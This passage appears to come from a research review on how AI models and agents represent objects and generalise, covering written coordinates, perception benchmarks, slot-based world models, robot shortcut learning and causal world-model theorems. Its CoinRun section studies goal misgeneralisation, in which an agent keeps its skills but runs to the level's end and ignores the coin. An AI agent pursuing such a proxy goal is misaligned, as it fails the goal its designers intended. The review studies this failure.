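Yan and colleagues propose that written coordinates help when a task involves objects that are hard to identify in words. Names like "the knife" and "the cake" are enough to answer a question about where the knife is, but someone counting forty similar grey shapes needs a way to track which ones they have already counted. A coordinate gives each shape a unique name, so it plays the same role in writing that a position ID plays in the activations.

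Three synthetic tasks tested the idea: following a tangled wire to its end, counting the copies of an outlined polygon, and following arrows from one grey blob to another. In the arrow task, the text-only model had to write descriptions such as "the blob at the middle left of the image (the sixth from the left)", while the model with coordinates wrote "[311, 632]". On wires, the model with coordinates scored 69.3% and the text-only model scored 24.4%. On polygons, the model with coordinates scored 95.2%, compared with 34.4% for a model that answered without reasoning.

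The team then added printed labels, so that the text-only model could write "blob 37". It now beat the model with coordinates on all three tasks. This is a good control because only the availability of a name changes. Each model was trained only once, but a difference of 45 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The team built BrickVision to test models on objects that are not easy to name, unlike those in most existing benchmarks. It has 1,000 questions about piles of toy bricks that share the same colours and differ only in small details of construction. A model has to point to two identical piles, point to the one pile without a copy, match a brick in a close-up to the full picture, or count bricks that meet some condition.

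| Model | Match close-up | Count | Find identical pair | Find pile without a copy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0% | 25.2% | 74.8% | 84.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.2% | 8.4% | 11.6% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.4% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to answer directly | 8.1% | 16.0% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
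| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on text reasoning | 85.2% | 66.4% | 39.1% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained with coordinates | 91.6% | 95.3% | 64.7% | 79.9% | 82.9% |

The last three rows show a clear benefit from coordinates, again largest in counting. The other models had no special training on these puzzles, so it would be unfair to rank them against the trained ones. GPT-6 Astra's lead shows that special training isn't necessary for most of the tasks. The lead could come from better use of coordinates or simply from better vision.

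The text-only model's 61.2% also suggests that "hard to describe" is a matter of degree. With enough training, a model can describe many of these piles in words, though words work less well than coordinates.

### Does step-by-step grounding predict generalisation?

The strongest claim about generalisation comes from Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness*. They measured grounding by whether the statements in a model's reasoning are true of the image or video. Their step grounding rate averages over the $N$ steps of the reasoning:

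$$\text{SGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{verified claims in step } i}{\text{all claims in step } i}$$

If a reasoning step mentions a red chair and a blue table, and automatic detectors find only the chair, the step scores 0.5. Rahman and colleagues measured the rate at which detectors found the mentioned objects for eight models on three benchmarks, which covered video questions, indoor navigation and household tasks. They then tested the models on unfamiliar objects, buildings and recipes. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the rate correlated at 0.83 with how well performance held up, a relationship they call a behavioural law.

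The evidence is much weaker than that. The 24 points come from only eight models, and the newest, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. On every benchmark, the eight models rank in the same order by step grounding rate as by ordinary accuracy. On the video questions, the correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is 0.99. The drop on unfamiliar data correlates almost equally well with either, at 0.99 for grounding and 0.98 for accuracy. The simplest reading is that better models describe images more accurately, answer more questions correctly and lose less on unfamiliar data.

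The paper offers three replies. First, the correlation is 0.78 among the five models of about the same size. Second, grounding still predicts performance after correcting for accuracy (0.68). Third, the paper claims that when two models are within a point of each other in accuracy, the one with better grounding always loses less, but the published scores contradict this. Each cell below gives the figure for Video-LLaVA first, then InternVL2-7B.

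| Benchmark | Accuracy | Step grounding rate | Points lost on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video questions | 71.4%, 72.1% | 62.1%, 63.8% | 8.6, 8.9 |
| Navigation | 62.7%, 63.4% | 58.4%, 59.7% | 8.6, 9.1 |
| Household tasks | 52.8%, 53.6% | 54.6%, 55.9% | 7.2, 7.5 |

InternVL2-7B had the better grounding on all three benchmarks but lost slightly more performance on each. The differences are small, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if better grounding helped models generalise.

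Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that grounding causes generalisation. To test that, researchers would have to change how well a model's reasoning matches the image, keep everything else the same and measure the effect on unfamiliar data. Yan and colleagues' matched training comes closest, although it changed the coordinates rather than whether each statement was true. They found a benefit only for counting.

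### Perception errors in current models

Newer models still make mistakes about what is in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and 18 models each answered every question six times.

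The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which measures how often a model would be right on all of 16 tries, four for each question in a family. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The errors are therefore concentrated in particular questions that a model gets wrong repeatedly.

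Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning reduced these errors much less than errors on text and symbols. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, another 2026 benchmark, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures from 24 models to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports that models are consistently weak on 2,876 perception questions that people find easy.

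These figures don't measure how often models misperceive ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 58% of the final set included an image. Individual volunteers answered the original question from each family correctly 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try accuracy on the full set.

The small benefit from extra reasoning fits the other evidence on written coordinates. Writing down an object's position can help a model keep track of an object it has already found, but it won't add details that the vision encoder hasn't encoded, such as whether a mug is steaming.

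## Agents that act: games, planning and robot manipulation

An agent that plays a game or moves a robot arm needs a goal as well as a representation of the objects around it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal.

### A coin at the end of the level

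Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin. A program generates varied levels, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

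An agent that runs to the end often touches the coin by accident, so its raw score can look good. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided hazards better, and it kept running right after passing the coin's position.

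The skills carried over because the agent needed them in training. Hazards appeared in different places in each level, so the agent could earn rewards reliably only by recognising and avoiding them. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, just as "cube" and "red" gave the same answers in the block world.

Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's choice of goal. Those agents had trained on levels like the test ones, so this is weak evidence of generalisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) has stronger evidence, because its agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level and then handled coins placed anywhere. Other games need more variation. In a maze with cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region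 that could contain the cheese was quite large.

A second maze experiment tested whether an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line would follow colour or shape. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Even a perfect representation of both objects' colours and shapes would not have determined which to choose, because each object shared one feature with the training goal.

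It is less clear whether the CoinRun agent represented the coin. Its network had two outputs, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate rose near the end of the level, and adding a coin made no discernible difference. This shows that the critic assigned no value to the coin, but the coin might still have been readable from the network's activations. The actor and critic also had different wrong goals. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times.

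### Planning with slots, patches and features trained from scratch

A planner can receive its goal at test time as a picture of the desired result, so researchers can study how it represents objects without also testing which goal it learned. One part of its world model encodes the current image, and another predicts how actions will change the encoding. The planner tries many sequences of actions in this model and keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A planner with slots measures closeness by the average squared distance between each predicted slot and the matching slot from the goal picture.

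Some evidence suggests that such world models encode objects. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used probes to recover the ball's horizontal position in Breakout from one model with an $R^2$ of 0.85, while probes on raw pixels and on an untrained model failed. The paddle's position could be recovered almost perfectly, but it could also be recovered from raw pixels, so that result is little evidence of what the model learned. Pushing the activations further along a probe's direction changed the predictions more. This is only weak evidence that the model uses the encoded position, because a larger push in a random direction might have the same effect, and Zhang measured the size of the change but not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

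*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compares a planner that uses slots built on a pretrained DINO model with two others. DINO-WM uses the patch vectors of a similar pretrained model, and LeWM uses a single vector from a network trained from scratch. In PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and in OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. On the unchanged tasks, the slot planner succeeded 84.7% of the time on PushT and 72.7% on OGBench-Cube. The second score is much less impressive because random actions succeed 48% of the time on OGBench-Cube, compared with 2% on PushT.

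When objects in PushT changed colour, the slot planner kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour lowered all three success rates. On OGBench-Cube, the slot planner and the patch-based DINO-WM stayed close to their original scores, while LeWM fell almost to the level of random actions when the background colour or camera angle changed. The pretrained features shared by the slot planner and DINO-WM therefore appear to provide most of the robustness, though slots may add some on PushT.

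But LeWM differs from the other two both in pretraining and in encoding the whole scene as one vector. Testing slots trained from scratch would help to separate these two explanations. *GOLeWM* (2026) trains such slots and reports that planning with them worked better on average than planning with the same model's single vector, although average success doesn't show how well they work when colours change. Its slots also didn't separate objects cleanly, since the slot that focused on the pusher also contained information about the block's position.

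Nazirjonov and colleagues found that all three of their planners failed when object shapes changed. They attribute the failures to contact physics, since an L-shaped block turns differently from a T-shaped one under the same push. Even a perfect encoding of the L wouldn't help a predictor that had learned only how a T moves.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports PushT success rates under separate changes for LeWM, DINO-WM and PLDM, another planner that learns its features from the task's recordings.

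| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Pusher's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Pusher's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block's size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Pusher's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

DINO-WM's score fell little when the pusher or the block changed colour. This fits the explanation from pretraining, but the model scored only 20% on the unchanged task, so its score had little room to fall. That task was evidently harder here than in the paper's standard test, where LeWM scored 94% and DINO-WM 92%. Changing the pusher's shape didn't lower PLDM's score, but changing the block's shape lowered the scores of all three models.

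Nazirjonov and colleagues also measured how cleanly the slots separated objects at different points in the slot model's training. On PushT, cleaner separation had a correlation of 0.96 with planning success, but later versions had also trained for longer, so other improvements could explain part of the correlation. A different slot model, whose slots visibly mixed objects with the background, still scored 74.7%, ten points below the model with cleaner slots.

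Clean separation can also break down when an agent acts. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) trained a world model that represents each object's position, size and appearance separately. They used seven combinations of shape and colour and held out two. The model predicted images of the held-out combinations about as well as familiar ones, but so did DreamerV3, which does not represent objects separately. An agent trained with the object-based model to lift an ordinary cube learned to reach it but struggled to grasp it, and did worse than DreamerV3. The model's object representations began to change up to ten frames before the arm touched anything. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that these changes misled the agent when it most needed accurate positions. They ran each agent only twice, and the lifting test involved no new combinations.

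### Slots for a robot that imitates

*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) tested slots in a simulated robot arm that learns by copying demonstrations. The arm had to pick up a red cube and carry it to a target. The same network chose the actions in every condition, and only the encoding of the two camera images changed.

| Encoding | Vectors per time step | Success |
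|---|---|---|
| One DINO vector per image | 2 | 32.6% |
| 4×4 grid of DINO patches per image | 32 | 31.7% |
| Seven slots per image, built on DINO | 14 | 55.0% |

The slots' advantage can't come from the number of vectors alone, because the patch grid had more than twice as many and did no better than the single vector. A full grid of 392 vectors scored 1.0%, but memory limits meant it had no access to earlier frames. The 4×4 grid is an imperfect control because it keeps only 16 of the 196 patches in each image, which could easily lose detail about a small cube, and because the slot module had extra training on photographs. A better comparison would be a learned layer that compressed all the patches to seven vectors without making the vectors compete.

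The result is also limited evidence about unfamiliar situations. The test placements were new, but they came from the same random process as the training placements, so the test was in distribution. Li and colleagues cite earlier, more relevant work by Chapin that found an advantage for slots under changes of lighting, texture and clutter.

Telling the robot where to put the cube mattered as much as using slots. Without the target's location in each camera image, the slot-based robot succeeded in 31.0% of attempts. It succeeded in 5.3% of attempts at a harder task, stacking one cube on another. In 72% of attempts it never grasped the cube, which Li and colleagues attribute to the arm hiding the cube from a camera. Their slots don't retain information about objects that are out of view.

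### Robots that follow the camera angle

Robots that follow written instructions can learn a shortcut much like the one in CoinRun. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026) trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The training data had two tasks, which involved picking up a bowl from different places, and each task had its own camera angle. A model could therefore use either the instruction or the camera angle to tell which bowl to pick up.

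The crossed test pairs each instruction with the other task's camera angle. Gerigk and colleagues report how often the robot completes the instructed task and how often, in crossed trials, it attempts the task that matches the angle instead (the shortcut rate). They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl's location. The arrows show the effect of a remedy they call task scrubbing.

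| Model | Success on training pairings | Success on crossed pairings | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% → 69% | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| π0.5 | 66% → 45% | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |
| MiniVLA | 50% → 44% | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% |
| SmolVLA | 62% → 74% | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% |

Before scrubbing, π0 almost always approached the wrong bowl. It had learned to find and approach both bowls, so giving each its own slot would not have helped it choose the right one. SmolVLA, trained on the same data, never took the shortcut but completed only 10% of the crossed trials. The test therefore needs to measure both how often a model attempts the wrong task and how often it completes the right one.

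To find where the shortcut enters, the team compared a model's final activations $h(x)$ on a crossed input with its average activations $c$ on the two training pairings:

$$m(x) = \frac{\|h(x) - c_{\text{task}}\| - \|h(x) - c_{\text{cue}}\|}{\|c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\|}$$

A positive value means the activations are closer to the pairing with the same camera angle than to the one with the same instruction. This score tracked the shortcut rate closely across models. The team then blocked attention to the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. In early layers, the image moved the activations towards the task that matched the camera angle. In SmolVLA, the instruction moved them back in later layers, but in shortcut-prone models this correction was weak or reversed.

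Task scrubbing adds a small classifier trained to identify the task from the image features, while the features are trained to make it fail. The features keep shifting, so the instruction becomes a more stable signal of the task. After training, a new linear probe could still identify the task from the image. The model still had the misleading information but relied on it less.

Scrubbing doesn't work reliably for every model. In one of three π0.5 training runs, the model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by its effect on crossed trials, which may have inflated the scores. On a real robot, where cup colour and a background towel revealed the task, scrubbing raised one model's success on crossed trials from 0% to 100%, but they trained that model only once per condition.

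### What robust agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) show in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under many distribution shifts must have learned a causal model. Such a model describes how the variables in an environment affect one another and what would happen if something changed them.

A shift $\sigma$ in their theorem is an outside change to one or more variables, such as fixing a variable's value, or a random mixture of such changes. The agent learns which shift has occurred and chooses a policy $\pi_\sigma$. Its expected reward $U$ must come within $\delta$ of the best possible:

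$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

The proof recovers the causal model by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a patient will recover. Patients given a drug recover with an unknown probability $p$. A shift gives the drug to a share $q$ of patients and prevents the rest from recovering, so a patient recovers with probability $qp$. The best prediction changes from "no" to "yes" when $qp$ passes 0.5. If a perfect agent switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8. Repeating this without the drug would give the recovery rate for untreated patients, and comparing it with $p$ would show the drug's effect.

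Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments that meet their conditions, an optimal agent's decisions determine the causal relations among all the variables that affect the reward. If the agent falls short of optimal by a small amount $\delta$, the probabilities recovered from its decisions have errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing.

"Learned" here means that someone who knew the agent's decisions under all these shifts could reconstruct the causal model from them. This doesn't imply that the agent has a separate internal variable for each object, or that a linear probe could find one. The theorem also requires success under a very large set of shifts, covering every variable in the environment, so it doesn't apply to a planner that copes with new colours but fails with new shapes.

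The original theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's actions affect the reward by changing the environment, which rules out CoinRun and robot manipulation. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended it to sequences of decisions of this kind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that can achieve many goals made of up to $n$ steps in a fully visible environment. If an agent succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, its choices reveal the probability $P$ of each outcome of an action with an error of at most

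$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an outcome has probability 0.5. If an agent achieves 51-step goals half as often as the best possible agent, we can estimate that probability from the agent to within about 0.14. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned a model of such probabilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the requirement from good performance on every goal to good average performance.

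These theorems show that an agent needs a model of its environment to succeed very broadly. Designers who build object representations into an agent are relying on the converse, that having the model leads to success. Richens and Everitt prove a limited version of this converse. Given a complete causal model and any reward that depends on its variables, one can work out the best policy for any shift they consider. Small errors in the model reduce the reward by a proportionally small amount.

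That result shows what could be computed from the model, but a trained agent may not compute it. The agent also has to use its model to pursue the right goal. The theorem takes the reward as given, whereas the CoinRun agent had to infer its goal from levels in which reaching the coin and reaching the end always coincided. It could have had a perfect causal model of the game, including the coin, and still used it to run to the end of the level.

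### Testing knowledge with a new task

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a way to test an agent's knowledge separately from its trained goal. The agent first interacts freely with an environment, without a reward, and can reset it at any time. It then enters a modified version with a stated objective and receives a score based only on what it does there. Like the inductive bias probe, WorldTest tests knowledge through new tasks, but it needs no fine-tuning or access to activations.

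AutumnBench applies the method to 43 small grid worlds, which range from imitations of Atari games to simulations of plant growth. Each has three tasks:

- Predict the hidden part of a final frame, choosing from six options.
- Notice when one of the environment's rules changes.
- Reach a given arrangement of part of the grid.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better than the models in every environment and on every type of task. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. All five models are well behind the current best models, so the measured gap is out of date.

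While exploring, people spent about a quarter of their actions either resetting the environment or waiting to see what happened, split about evenly between the two. No model spent more than 7% on both combined. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as if changing one thing at a time to learn its effect. A model that explores badly may never collect the evidence it needs, so a low score doesn't show that it can't build a good world model. Giving the models a person's record of exploration before the test would help separate poor exploration from poor world modelling.
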